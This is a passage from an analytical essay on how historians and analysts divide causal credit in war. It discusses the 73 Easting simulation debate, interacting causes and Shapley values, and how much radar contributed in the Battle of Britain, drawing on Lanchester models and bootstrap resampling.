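### How much one battle can show

The journal *International Security* published three replies to Biddle in 1997, from Daryl Press, Thomas Keaney, and Thomas Mahnken with Barry Watts. Keaney and Watts had helped write the Gulf War Air Power Survey, so the dispute was partly between people who had studied the air war and an analyst whose institute had simulated the ground war. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), Biddle quotes the replies and answers them point by point.

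Mahnken and Watts objected that Biddle had drawn conclusions about a whole war from one brief engagement. Keaney (1997), in *The Linkage of Air and Ground Power in the Future of Conflict*, added that 73 Easting was unusual, because the Iraqis had rarely massed on a defensive front of any size. Biddle replied that the simulation filled about eight of his article's 40 pages, and that the rest used evidence from the whole ground war. The force blocking VII Corps had at least 1,200 armoured vehicles on a front of more than 80 kilometres. Only about 100 of these vehicles were at 73 Easting, and the corps's other battles against this force were just as one-sided.

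This seems a good answer to Keaney, but only a partial answer to Mahnken and Watts. The wider evidence weakens the single-cause explanations, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the same American troops, with the same equipment, had met competent Iraqis, because that never happened in the war. For that, Biddle relies on the mock battles in the Mojave and the simulation, and only the simulation holds everything else constant.

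Keaney also argued that even if the Guard had stopped the cavalry, the stronger American units behind would have overrun it. He was probably right, but Biddle was explaining casualties, not who won. If every leading unit had lost 70 per cent of its vehicles, the coalition would still have driven Iraq out of Kuwait, but with many more casualties.

### The assumptions inside the simulation

In Janus, every crew performs to American standards unless the analyst enters an error. Biddle entered two errors for the Iraqis but left out their poor gunnery, poor maintenance and inability to coordinate their fire. Correcting the two errors therefore gives the simulated Iraqis something close to an American army with Soviet equipment. Biddle acknowledges this and warns that the real Guard would have needed far more than better-dug positions and a working radio to do as well as the simulated one.

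The result also depends on how the Iraqi tanks are dug in. The US Army ran its own Janus tests with better Iraqi positions, but these hid only the tanks' hulls and left the turrets exposed throughout. Its results were much closer to the runs in which Biddle corrected one error than to the run with almost 50 American losses. Biddle's ramp is standard Western practice, so his assumption is fair for a skilled army. Still, this detail, which few readers would notice, accounts for most of the difference between heavy American losses and an easy victory.

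The simulated Americans also could not react. In every run their vehicles followed the routes they had taken in the real battle, though some arrived late in the strung-out version. Biddle defends this by citing an interview in which McMaster said his plan would have been the same under the altered conditions. But a plan made before the battle doesn't show how a commander would respond to heavy losses. An officer who had lost a third of his vehicles in a few minutes would probably have pulled back and called for artillery, so the figure of almost 50 is likely too high. The figure of 65 vehicles lost in Christenson and Zirkle's test is likely too high for the same reason.

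Christenson and Zirkle could run each version only three times. With so few runs, chance could easily explain a difference between 2 and 5 losses, but not one between 2 and 50.

Weapons data are a more general weakness. A dissertation published by RAND examined the data sources for the simulations the Defense Department uses when deciding what to buy, and found that none adequately represents how weapons behave in combat. Tests on a range measure how often a gun hits when nobody is shooting back. That may not have mattered much in this battle, because American crews hit with 85 per cent of their shots, better than peacetime standards. The Iraqis shot far worse than any test would have predicted.

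Even with these problems, a simulation lets an analyst change one factor, hold the rest constant and repeat the battle until chance averages out. This is its main advantage, since no comparison of real battles allows it. But a simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions, so its result is most convincing when it holds under reasonable changes to them. The finding that the Iraqis could have inflicted much heavier losses probably does hold, although the exact number changes with the assumptions.

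### The treatment of air power

Mahnken, Watts and Keaney all thought Biddle had neglected the air campaign. Mahnken and Watts wrote that bombing had blinded the Iraqi army and pinned it down, and that the units still able to fight were "irrelevant to the outcome of the conflict". They also attributed how badly the Iraqis fought largely to the air campaign.

Biddle replied that this supposedly blind and immobile army had moved about five divisions into VII Corps's path after the ground war began. Bombing also could not explain why Iraqi engineers did not know how to dig in a tank. Iraq had shown much the same failings in its long war against Iran in the 1980s, when it faced hardly any threat from the air.

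Biddle is persuasive about where the incompetence came from. His simulation also includes air power, and removing it raises American losses from 16 to 40, even though no bombs were dropped in the battle. But the simulation represents air supremacy only by leaving Iraqi tanks empty. It omits other indirect effects that Biddle himself lists, such as destroyed command posts and slower movement. The critics are therefore right that the simulation can't measure the whole contribution of air power, even though Biddle's theory can account for it.

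Mahnken and Watts offered their own explanation, "situation awareness", meaning a better grasp of what is happening on the battlefield. Their two examples were Iraqi attacks at Khafji and at the Burqan oil field. Biddle pointed out that both attacks surprised the coalition and that it won anyway, so the examples are weak evidence that awareness was decisive.

### Whether skill alone would have been enough

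Press objected that the coalition had two advantages, skill and technology, and that neither was necessary because either would have been enough. He cited Burqan as evidence that skill was sufficient, because Marines without advanced equipment repelled an Iraqi attack there without loss. His evidence for technology was Wadi al Batin, where Iraqi T-72s hit M1A1s at close range but failed to penetrate their armour.

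Biddle has a strong answer on Wadi al Batin. The Iraqis there were no more skilled than elsewhere. At least 76 T-72s, firing from stationary positions at very short range, scored between four and 11 hits. They knocked out four M1A1s by hitting the thinner armour on the side or rear. Better troops would have looked for such shots. In the Second World War, 70 per cent of German gun hits on American Sherman tanks struck the sides or rear. The coalition also had thousands of lighter vehicles that any tank gun could destroy.

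He replied that the Marines at Burqan were defending, and later met Iraqi troops in the open. Defenders have often repelled clumsy attacks without loss, while most of the coalition's battles were attacks on prepared positions. This is a fair point. He also cited his simulation, in which the Americans lose far more vehicles without their technology even though the Iraqis still make both errors.

That second argument is weaker than it looks because the simulated Iraqis shoot as well as Americans. Biddle's figures for Wadi al Batin show that real Iraqi gunners could barely hit a tank even at very short range. Against them, Americans without thermal sights or air supremacy would surely have lost fewer than 40 vehicles, and perhaps not many more than they did lose. The simulation therefore doesn't test Press's claim that the actual gap in skill would have been enough. The earlier wars are better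 evidence, because skilled armies with older weapons also won them, but with loss rates at least ten times as high.

Much of the disagreement between Press and Biddle arises because they were explaining different things. Press asked why the result was so one-sided, and counted 1967 as a similar case. Biddle wanted to explain why 1991 differed from 1967. A large advantage in skill may well have been enough for a victory like that of 1967, while the much lower losses of 1991 also required the new technology. If so, skill and technology both pass the but-for test for the low losses, and supporters of either can credit it with almost the entire saving in lives.

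## Dividing the credit among causes that work together

If supporters of skill and supporters of technology can each claim almost the entire saving in lives, their shares add up to nearly 200 per cent. This can happen without any arithmetic error whenever causes work together. The question "what percentage was due to technology?" has a good answer only in special cases.

### When the shares add up

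*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006), a genetics article first published in 1974, describes two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks measures his contribution fairly. But if one lays all the bricks while the other mixes the mortar, it is absurd to compare their contributions by the volumes of brick and mortar. Analysts can likewise count the damage done by each of two gun batteries shelling separate depots, but a tank's gun and the sight its gunner aims with are more like the bricks and mortar, because they produce hits together.

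A hypothetical brigade destroys 20 enemy vehicles in a typical battle and can get new sights, extra training or both.

| Vehicles destroyed | Old sights | New sights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20 | 30 |
| Extra training | 50 | 60 in one version, 90 in another |

In the version where the brigade destroys 60 vehicles with both, the sights add 10 vehicles with or without the training, and the training adds 30 with or without the sights. Together they add 40 to the 20 the brigade was already destroying, so the sights account for 25 per cent of the improvement and the training for 75 per cent.

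In the version with 90, the sights add 10 vehicles for ordinary troops but 40 for well-trained ones. This is an interaction, and its size is the joint gain minus the two separate gains:

(90 − 20) − (30 − 20) − (50 − 20) = 30

The brigade destroyed those 30 vehicles only because it had both the sights and the training. An analyst can credit them to the sights, to the training or half to each, and all three choices fit the table equally well. Much of the Gulf War writing that Biddle reviewed named several causes but explained each one's effect separately, as if the effects could be added together.

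Epidemiologists face the same problem when several causes produce a disease together. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland 2005) gives a hypothetical example using head and neck cancer. Each year, the disease develops in 12 of every 100,000 people who both smoke and drink, 4 of every 100,000 who only smoke, and 3 of every 100,000 who only drink. Without smoking, the first group's rate would be 3, so smoking accounts for 75 per cent of their cases. Without drinking, it would be 4, so drinking accounts for 67 per cent. These shares add up to 142 per cent because some cases needed both causes and are counted twice.

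Rothman and Greenland also describe a dispute of the 1970s, when government scientists estimated that as much as 40 per cent of cancer came from exposures at work. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet and alcohol and objected that too little was left for work to explain. The objection fails because one case can have several causes. An analyst makes the same mistake by arguing that technology can explain at most 20 per cent of a victory because training and numbers explain 80.

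### Thermal sights and surprise

In the simulation of 73 Easting, the Americans had thermal sights and surprise, because the Iraqi outposts gave no warning. Four of the runs covered every combination of having or lacking these two advantages. In all four, the Iraqi tanks stood behind loose sand and the coalition controlled the air.

| American vehicles lost | Iraqis warned | Iraqis surprised |
|---|---|---|
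| Without thermal sights | 39 | 16 |
| With thermal sights | About 2 | 2 |

Together, the two advantages save 37 vehicles, cutting losses from 39 to 2. If an analyst counts the sights first, they get credit for all 37, because the sights alone cut losses to 2 and surprise adds nothing further. If the analyst counts surprise first, it gets credit for 23, because surprise alone cuts losses to 16, and the sights get the remaining 14. The sights' share is therefore 37 or 14 depending on the order, and there is no reason in the battle itself to prefer one order to the other.

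One way to settle this is to average over the orders in which the causes can be added. Lloyd Shapley introduced this method in 1953, and it became a central idea in the theory of cooperative games (Hart 2008, *Shapley Value*). *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley 1967) describes a player's value as "his expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Here the players are causes added one at a time in a random order, and each gets credit for the average difference it makes when added.

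| Order of counting | Saved by sights | Saved by surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Sights first | 37 | 0 |
| Surprise first | 14 | 23 |
| Average | 25.5 | 11.5 |

The averages add up to 37, so the sights get 69 per cent of the credit. (The half-vehicles come from the arithmetic, and a few runs of a disputed simulation cannot support such precision.)

The method treats the listed causes fairly, but their shares depend on how the analyst draws up the list. Suppose a thermal sight is useless without a gunner trained to read its picture, and an analyst lists the sight and the training separately. With surprise, that makes three causes and six possible orders. The method now credits surprise with 15.3 vehicles, and the sight and the training with 10.8 each. The sight's share has fallen from 69 to 29 per cent, although nothing about the battle has changed.

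An airman could also object to the list. Surprise worked so well partly because the bombing had driven Iraqi crews out of their tanks, so aircraft deserve some of the credit for its effect. The table doesn't show this because the coalition controls the air in every run.

Adding air power as a third cause would require eight runs, one for each combination of causes. Five causes would require 32 runs, but Biddle's set, which varies five things, contains only eight.

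### Two errors that each look harmless

The runs in which the Americans keep both thermal sights and air supremacy form a second table, which covers the two Iraqi errors.

| American vehicles lost | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks behind loose sand | 2 | About 2 |
| Tanks dug in properly | 5 | Almost 50 |

The Iraqis made both errors. Correcting both adds about 48 American losses, but correcting either one alone hardly changes the total. An Iraqi inquiry that applied the but-for test to one error at a time would therefore have cleared both the engineers and the outposts, even though their errors together help explain why American losses were so low.

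Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when more than one cause was present and each would have been enough to produce it. Gray's account of the German defeat raised this problem. Analysts can solve it by testing causes together as well as one at a time, but that quickly becomes laborious, since ten possible causes make 45 pairs.

In *Weighted Explanations in History*, Northcott (2008) suggests that several causes lay behind the decision to drop the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and that each probably made little difference by itself. In his Waterloo example, by contrast, he assumes that neither the British nor the Prussians could have beaten Napoleon alone. Each army therefore made the whole difference between victory and failure, even if the British had ten times as many men, and the two shares add up to 200 per cent.

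Shapley averages hide this contrast because they divide the credit about equally in both cases. At Waterloo they give each army half. For the Iraqi errors they give 25.5 vehicles to the bad positions and 22.5 to the missing warning. But Napoleon needed to keep only one of the two armies away, while the Iraqis had to correct both errors. Correcting only the bad positions would have changed the result by far fewer than 25 vehicles.

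Averages over many cases can hide interaction between causes. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) shows this with two imaginary patients, and the same reasoning applies to two battles. In the first, either drones or artillery would be enough for victory. In the second, the army needs both. Drones without artillery would win one of the two battles, artillery without drones would win one, and the two together would win both. The totals would be the same if only drones mattered in one battle and only artillery in the other, with no interaction in either. An analyst who saw only the totals would conclude that the effects add.

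### Whether a correct share exists

The argument that interacting causes have no correct shares draws mainly on Lewontin, Northcott and the philosopher Elliott Sober. It can be set out in five steps:

1. The strength of a cause in a particular case is the difference it made, which is the outcome with it minus the outcome without it in the same conditions.
2. When causes interact, this difference depends on which other causes are present.
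3. Percentage shares require one figure for each cause, and the figures must add up to the whole effect.
4. No fact about the event picks out a single set of figures that does this.
5. Interacting causes therefore have no uniquely correct shares.

Sober's "Apportioning Causal Responsibility" (1988) distinguishes how much a cause contributed from how much difference it made. When gravity and an electric force pull on the same particle, physicists can calculate how much each contributes because each force has its own component. Sights and surprise have no such components, so an analyst can measure only the difference each one makes.

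The fourth step is the easiest to challenge, because the other causes were in fact present, so the right figures are arguably those for the battle as it happened. Removing the sights from that battle adds 14 losses, and removing the surprise adds none. Those figures are definite, but they account for only 14 of the 37 vehicles, so they fail the third step. At 73 Easting an analyst can have figures that the event fixes or figures that add up to the total, but not both. Shapley's method makes the figures add up by adopting a convention.

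Lewontin concludes that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to assign quantities to the causes of a single event. Northcott thinks interaction poses no special problem, because a cause has many strengths, one for each set of conditions. The two disagree less than it seems, because Lewontin denies that one can split an effect into parts, while Northcott measures differences and does not expect them to add up. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees had used tools from voting theory to define each cause's share of the credit. Northcott's *Partial Explanations in Social Science* (2012) objects that it is a mistake to imagine "a fixed pie of causal credit".

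Some historians try to rank causes by treating the deeper one as more important. On this view, factories matter more than tanks because the factories made the tanks. Northcott rejects this reasoning. If an early cause raises the chance of a result from 10 to 20 per cent, and a later cause raises it from 20 to 70, the later cause was more important, even if the early one helped produce it.

Scientists have also tried to avoid the problem by dividing up the variation among many cases instead of the effect in one. Lewontin's main objection to the usual technique, analysis of variance, is that its results depend on which cases are in the sample. Rothman and Greenland retell an example about chickens that develop yellow legs only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds will call the trait genetic, while one who keeps only the susceptible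 breed and varies the feed will attribute it to diet. Similarly, a study of armies with identical tanks would attribute all the differences in their results to factors other than tanks, such as skill.

Lewontin adds that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation, which would be impossible if the technique had separated the causes. For example, if the four combinations in the table of sights and surprise were equally common, losses would have a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of about 15 vehicles. If every enemy were warned, surprise would no longer vary, but the standard deviation would rise to 18.5.

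### Averages and budgets

A defence planner may object that this doesn't help with the budget. Planners have to decide what to buy before they know whether the next enemy will be alert, so they need an estimate of the technology's average effect.

This is a good reply if they choose the right average. With two causes, the Shapley figure for the sights is half of 37 plus half of 14, or 25.5, which is the expected saving when the enemy is equally likely to have a warning or not. A planner who expects four enemies in five to be warned should instead use 0.8 × 37 + 0.2 × 14, or 32.4. This is the expected saving under that assumption, and people can debate whether four in five is realistic.

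Splitting the budget 69 to 31 to match the Shapley shares would be a mistake, because the shares average over cases in which each advantage saves a different number of vehicles. Against badly dug-in tanks, an army with neither advantage that can afford only one should buy thermal sights, which save 37 vehicles, rather than surprise, which saves 23. Once it has the sights, adding surprise saves almost nothing. The planner also has to consider more skilled enemies, because against properly dug-in tanks surprise saves an army with thermal sights about 45 vehicles.

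Questions about what would happen if something were added or removed in stated conditions still have a definite answer, however strongly the causes interact. With the Iraqis badly dug in and unwarned, and the coalition in control of the air, removing the thermal sights adds 14 losses in the simulation. Removing both the sights and the surprise adds 37. The question must also specify what replaces whatever is removed, as with the petrol in the Battle of Britain.

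Pearce and Greenland recommend reporting the separate and joint effects of causes. For two causes, that means giving all four numbers in the table. Northcott points out that a question can have a definite answer that is very hard to find. In a real battle, historians can observe only one of the four numbers, and they have to estimate the other three from other battles, experiments or models.

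## Estimating what radar did in the Battle of Britain

In the summer and autumn of 1940 the German air force, the Luftwaffe, tried to win control of the air over southern England, which both sides thought necessary for an invasion. Royal Air Force (RAF) fighters stopped the Luftwaffe from gaining control. Because the British had radar, historians have to estimate how the Battle of Britain would have gone without it.

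World History Encyclopedia quotes Wing Commander Max Aitken as saying that radar "really won the Battle of Britain". He said that without it the RAF would have had to keep fighters in the air on standing patrols, and it had too few aircraft and pilots for that. Sholto Douglas, who took over Fighter Command in November 1940, was more cautious. The RAF Museum's *RADAR* quotes him as saying that the British might never have won without the radar chain. Aitken's statement is more useful to an analyst because it explains how radar helped, though he gave no figure for how many patrols radar made unnecessary.

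### From the radar station to the fighter

Hugh Dowding commanded the fighters during the battle. Dowding (1946), in *The Battle of Britain*, a despatch he had written in 1941, describes how a warning reached a pilot:

1. Chain Home radar stations stood about 50 kilometres apart along the coast. They detected aircraft at about 130 kilometres on average, but missed anything flying below 300 metres. Smaller stations covered low-flying aircraft out to about 50 kilometres.
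2. The stations reported to a filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters. Staff there removed surplus reports, built up tracks and tried to tell British aircraft from German ones.
3. They telephoned the tracks to operations rooms at every level of command, where plotters moved counters on large map tables.
4. Once a raid crossed the coast, the Observer Corps tracked it by eye and ear, because radar did not cover the land.
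5. A group commander decided which sector should meet the raid and how many fighters to send. The sector commander chose the squadrons and steered them by radio. He knew where they were because selected fighters sent out a signal for 15 seconds in every minute, and ground stations took bearings on it.

Dowding wrote that nothing else could have provided radar's warnings. He also wrote that without the Observer Corps the fighters would rarely have intercepted anything inland. Inland interceptions therefore depended on both radar and the observers, and any division of the credit between them would be arbitrary, as with other joint causes.

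For this reason many historians credit the whole system. Holwell and Checkland (1998) make this argument in *An information system won the war*. Wilson and Robinson, in *Soft systems methodology and dialectics in an information environment*, think the management theory behind Holwell and Checkland's account doesn't adequately explain the events, though this doesn't imply that the system was unimportant. David Zimmerman's history of British radar, *Britain's Shield* (2001), and Stephen Bungay's history of the battle, *The Most Dangerous Enemy* (2000), also treat radar as one part of a larger organization.

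Much of that organization was older than radar. According to Alexander's *‘Despised and Neglected’?*, the British built the first integrated air defence in 1917, with ground observers, an operations centre and a unified command, after German bombers had killed 162 people in a single raid on London. The RAF kept developing this model between the wars, so when Robert Watson-Watt proposed detecting aircraft by radio in 1935, it already had a system to feed the information into.

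Connecting radar to headquarters took work. In the first radar exercise, engineers tried to show each aircraft's position at headquarters as a bright spot on a cathode-ray tube. According to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, the device was so unreliable that they soon gave it up and telephoned the results instead. The RAF's *Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* lists supervising the filter room and studying the limits of radar among the early tasks of Fighter Command's scientists.

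### German radar

Germany also had good radar. Its Freya sets gave early warning at around 100 kilometres, and its Würzburgs were accurate enough to aim anti-aircraft guns. But in 1940 it lacked a comparable way of using radar to direct fighters. On 18 December 1939 German radar detected 22 British bombers more than 100 kilometres away as they approached Wilhelmshaven, but slow reporting delayed the fighters. The Germans still brought down 12 of the bombers, which were flying unescorted in a clear sky. Evidently a defence could do well in good conditions even when it used radar poorly.

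The BBC's *Battle of Britain* notes that the Luftwaffe had no co-ordinated ground control in August 1940 and that its different units could barely talk to each other in the air. Both air forces had radar and only the British had a good system for using it, but they were also doing different things. German radar on the French coast did not reach as far as London, so a better control system would have helped the attackers much less than it helped the defenders. Jon Lindsay's *Strategic and Organizational Conditions for Success* similarly argues that the British had a well-managed solution to a well-constrained problem, and that the Germans faced an inherently harder one. The comparison supports the claim that radar sets were not enough by themselves, but it can't show how much the British system added.

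### Interceptions before radar

The RAF's exercises between the wars show how well the older system could intercept raids. Alexander reports that in 1927 the defenders intercepted half of the raids. In 1928 only nine of 57 daytime raids got past them. In 1931 they intercepted 83 per cent of daytime raids on London and 46 per cent of those at night. If the 1931 daytime rate still applied in 1940, radar could have added at most 17 percentage points to the share of daytime raids intercepted.

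It almost certainly didn't apply. Bombers had become much faster, and by 1933 the head of Britain's air defences was warning that the Observer Corps could no longer give enough notice. Exercises were also easier for the defence, since nobody was shooting at the fighters or bombing their airfields.

Popular accounts often say instead that an interception rate of 30 to 50 per cent was excellent before the war and about 90 per cent was normal during the battle. The pre-war range is hard to reconcile with the 1931 result unless the two measure different things, such as the share of raids intercepted and the share of squadrons that made contact. If five squadrons search for a raid and only one finds it, the rate is 100 per cent by the first measure and 20 per cent by the second.

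A rough calculation shows why warning time mattered. If bombers fly at 320 kilometres an hour and observers first see them at the coast, an airfield 65 kilometres inland has 12 minutes' warning. Pilots at "readiness" had five minutes to take off, and a fighter of 1940 needed nearly ten more to climb to 6,000 metres, so the fighters would arrive too late. Radar that detects the bombers 130 kilometres out to sea adds 24 minutes. Observers alone would give almost no warning for a target on the coast, but might give just enough for London. There was therefore an interaction between radar and target, because radar's effect depended on what the Germans were attacking.

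The alternative was to have fighters already in the air. If a squadron of 12 could spend an hour on its patrol line before another had to replace it, keeping one squadron there through 14 hours of August daylight would have taken 168 sorties (flights by single aircraft), and keeping four there would have taken 672. On its busiest days Fighter Command flew roughly 700 to 1,000 sorties, so four squadrons on constant patrol would have used two-thirds or more of them. On 15 September it had more than 20 squadrons in the air against a single large raid. This estimate is crude, and the RAF could have patrolled only when raids were likely, but it suggests that Aitken was right about the direction of the effect and that the effect was large.

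Some evidence also comes from the battle itself. In October the Germans sent fighters carrying bombs at very high altitude, and the warning system missed a considerable proportion of these raids or reported them too late. Dowding had to go back to standing patrols, which he said "cut at the roots" of a system designed to keep aircraft on the ground until there was something to intercept. In the second half of the month, ten large formations flew south from Duxford, near Cambridge. Nine found no enemy aircraft, and the other shot down one.

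This resembles a natural experiment in which radar partly fails. The defenders did worse, but the Germans had also replaced their bombers with fighters, which are harder to catch and shoot down. Dowding adds that British pilots at such heights often could not see the aircraft they shot down crash, so the recorded loss ratio made British results look worse than they were.

German bombing did not give analysts a stretch of coast without radar to compare with the rest. It damaged three radar stations in the south, and the worst damage took about a month to repair. On 15 August Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, doubted that there was any point in continuing to attack the stations, because none had gone out of action. Each station's range was more than twice the distance to the next one, so its neighbours would have covered much of any gap.

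### Equations of attrition

Researchers have done more quantitative work on the Battle of Britain than on most battles because its records are so good. Few air battles are well documented on both sides, and the Dupuy Institute's *The Battle of Britain Data Base* (2019) calls this one the exception. The institute assembled a detailed account of every day of the battle.

The standard model of attrition comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer of the First World War period. MacKay (2006), in *Lanchester combat models*, presents it as a fight between R red and G green units. Each red unit destroys r green ones in a unit of time, and each green unit destroys g red ones:

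dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

So each side loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the fight:

rR² − gG² = constant

This is called the square law because the numbers are squared. If 30 aircraft fight 20 equally good ones to the finish, the constant is 900 − 400 = 500. The larger force ends with the square root of 500, or about 22 aircraft, so it has lost about 8 and destroyed 20. A commander who believes this should fight in large formations. In 1940, some British officers wanted to use "Big Wings" of several squadrons. Keith Park, who commanded the fighters in the south-east, often sent one or two squadrons at a time because a Big Wing took too long to assemble.

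Johnson and MacKay (2011), in *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain*, fitted a more general version of Lanchester's model to the daily sorties and losses from 14 August to 30 October. They estimated the powers to which each side's numbers are raised instead of assuming them. In the best fit, British losses were proportional to German sorties to the power 1.2, and German losses to German sorties to the power 0.9. Doubling German sorties in that fit multiplies British losses by about 2.3 and German losses by about 1.9, so the Luftwaffe did relatively better on days when it flew more sorties.

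Under the square law, German losses should depend on how many British fighters were shooting. In the data, German losses depended more on how many German aircraft came, and the ratio of losses did not depend significantly on the ratio of forces. These results give little support to the square-law argument for Big Wings. Lanchester's equations have done poorly on land too. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004) found that no version with constant coefficients fits those battles very well.

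The control system sent up more fighters when more Germans came, so the effects of British and German sortie numbers are hard to separate. The result therefore doesn't show that British sorties hardly mattered, or that radar was saving something of little value by reducing the need for them. The German numbers are also uncertain. The mathematicians and historians at York who continued this work describe their German figures as British estimates, and Dowding warned that radar's estimates of numbers were sometimes wrong by 300 or 400 per cent. The equations also contain no separate term for radar, and its effect is mixed into how many fighters met the enemy and how well they fought.

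### Drawing days from a lottery machine

Fagan, Horwood and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrapping the Battle of Britain*, use a method called the bootstrap instead of equations of combat. It treats the days of the battle as a sample of the days that might have happened. The University of York's *Mathematicians put famous Battle of Britain “what if” scenarios to the test* (2020) compares the method to a lottery machine in which each ball is one day. The computer draws a ball, records that day's losses, puts the ball back and draws again until it has a full campaign. If the RAF lost 2, 5 and 20 pilots on three days, the losses in a resampled campaign might be 5, 5 and 2, or 20, 20 and 5. Fagan and colleagues built 10,000 campaigns for each scenario.

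In a weighted bootstrap, the analyst changes the odds of drawing certain days. On 7 September the Luftwaffe switched its main effort from airfields to London, which many historians consider its great mistake. Fagan and colleagues simulated the campaign without this switch by replacing the London days with more draws from the two weeks before 7 September.

They also needed a definition of defeat. They chose pilots, since Britain was building more than enough fighters, and calculated Fighter Command's strength on each day as

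1,259 + (0.85 × 11 × days elapsed) − pilots lost

The first number is the strength in early July, and 11 is the average number of new pilots a day. Each new pilot counts as 0.85 of an experienced one because novices were more likely to be lost in their first month. In the simulation, the Germans invade if this strength stays below a threshold for about ten days before a date with suitable tides.

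Nobody knows the right threshold, so Fagan and colleagues derived thresholds from what a historian might believe about Britain's chances. A historian who thinks the British had an even chance of winning the real battle should set the threshold at 1,437.5 pilots, because half of the resampled campaigns fall below that number. One who puts the chance at 97.7 per cent should set it at 1,328.5. The table shows how each historian's estimate of the chance of a British victory should then change.

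| Scenario | Starting from 50% | Starting from 84% | Starting from 97.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switch to London | 9.1% | 31.2% | 63.7% |
| Campaign starts three weeks earlier | 0.3% | 3.8% | 18.0% |
| Early start and no switch | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Heavier attacks on airfields, none on London | 1.1% | 9.0% | 33.6% |
| Early start and heavier attacks on airfields | Almost 0 | 0.01% | 0.4% |

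The university's press release said that an early start and a focus on airfields would together have cut a 98 per cent chance to 34 per cent, and Legion Magazine's *Mathematicians’ stab at alternative history unwelcome among WW II buffs* repeated the claim. In the study, targeting airfields alone cuts the chance to 34 per cent, and both changes together cut it to 0.4 per cent.

Much of the early start's large effect comes from pilot numbers. Fighter Command had 165 fewer pilots in mid-June than in early July, which is three times the gap of 54.5 pilots between one historian's threshold and the next. An early start would also have let the Germans invade in late August, before training had made up the difference. Fagan and colleagues doubt that such a start was possible, because the Luftwaffe was busy in France for most of June and lost 1,428 aircraft there.

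All three thresholds are higher than the 1,259 pilots Fighter Command started with, so it can "lose" in the simulation while having more pilots than at the start. The calculation also leaves out German losses. The BBC puts many Luftwaffe units at 20 to 40 per cent of full strength around the beginning of September, and some British front-line units in the south-east at about 75 per cent. If that is right, the Luftwaffe might not have been able to repeat its best two weeks for another month. The British might also have changed their tactics. The result for the switch to London therefore supports the claim that airfield attacks were increasing RAF pilot losses better than it supports the claim that continuing them would have won the campaign.

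### How narrow the margin was

The study leaves each historian to choose a starting estimate, and historians disagree widely. Derek Wood and Derek Dempster called their classic account *The Narrow Margin* (1961). Dowding thought the situation "critical in the extreme" and objected when an official pamphlet said his squadrons had ended the battle stronger than they began it. By September he was stripping quieter sectors of trained pilots to keep up the defence of the south-east.

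Bungay, by contrast, argues that the Luftwaffe never came close to winning, and Alexander cites the historian John Ferris, who regards the battle as a walk-over. British factories were producing about 400 modern fighters a month, and Dowding could have withdrawn his fighters north of the Thames and brought them back to oppose an invasion. The two sides disagree partly because Britain had plenty of aircraft but was short of experienced pilots, and Dowding was judging his strength by the number of pilots.

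Because the British had radar, a wide margin would not show that radar was unimportant. Without it, the margin might have been narrow or might have disappeared.

### Why the bootstrap cannot remove radar

Resampling the recorded days with different weights can make some kinds of day more or less common, but it can't produce a kind of day that never happened. The Luftwaffe attacked airfields on some days and London on others, so an analyst can change the proportion of each. But the British had radar every day, so no choice of weights can simulate a campaign without it.

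Even a factor that did vary during the battle can produce a misleading estimate. When Fagan and colleagues reran the battle with weather more typical than that of 1940, Britain's estimated chance of winning rose from 50 to 58 per cent, but they warn that the weather itself probably had little to do with the rise. Clear days were more common in some phases of the battle than in others, so changing the weather also changed what the Germans were attacking, and nothing in the procedure revealed this.

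To estimate how the battle would have gone without radar, an analyst would need a model of interception. The model would have to estimate how much warning the defenders would have had of each raid, how likely fighters would have been to reach it in time, how many fighters would have been on patrol instead of waiting on the ground, and what both sides would have lost. Raids that radar missed or reported late could provide some of the data. But most of them flew very low or very high, so they would be a poor guide to how a large, undetected raid at ordinary height would have gone.

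The definition of defeat would have to change too. Suppose Fighter Command meets 80 per cent of raids with radar and loses ten pilots a day, but meets only 40 per cent without it. In the study's formula, new pilots add the equivalent of just over nine experienced ones a day, so with radar its strength slowly falls. If losses drop in proportion, it loses only five pilots a day without radar, and its strength grows. By the study's criterion, losing radar would make a British victory more likely. Pilot strength is a reasonable measure when the fighters can find the enemy, but a model without radar would also have to include bomb damage, aircraft destroyed on the ground and German losses.

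### What radar probably contributed

The safest conclusion is that radar was not sufficient by itself, because it needed the filter room, the observers, the radio control and the fighters, most of which originated before radar. It is nearly as certain that radar gave much earlier warning of most raids than the observers could, which made many patrols unnecessary. Without radar, bombers would often have hit coastal targets and forward airfields before the fighters could climb to meet them. Raids on London would have been easier to intercept, so radar was probably most valuable in August and the first week of September, when the forward airfields were under attack.

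Whether Fighter Command would have lost is much less certain, and depends on what would have replaced radar. If every station had failed in July 1940, the RAF would have had to improvise patrols with pilots who hadn't trained for them. The RAF would have had years to prepare if nobody had invented radar. It might have recruited more observers or kept its fighters further inland, as in its 1923 plan, which began the defended zone 56 kilometres from the coast. Historians who say that the British would have lost without radar usually seem to be imagining a sudden failure, which makes radar look more important than if it had never been invented.

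The claim that radar saved Britain from invasion is weaker still, because the success of an invasion depended on more than the air battle. Without radar, the Luftwaffe might have won control of the air over Kent and Sussex for a few weeks, but the German army would still have had to cross the Channel in slow barges against the Royal Navy.

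## Statistics on many battles and wars

Britain had radar on every day of the Battle of Britain, but across many battles and wars, some armies had a given technology and others did not. Political scientists and military analysts use these differences to estimate a technology's average effect. They usually do this with regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while the other recorded factors stay the same.

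### How a regression on battles works

The data form a table in which each row is usually one army in one battle, or one state in one war. One column holds the outcome, such as whether that side won or its loss-exchange ratio (the number of casualties it suffered for each one it inflicted). The other columns hold factors that might explain the outcome, such as troop numbers, training, terrain and technology.

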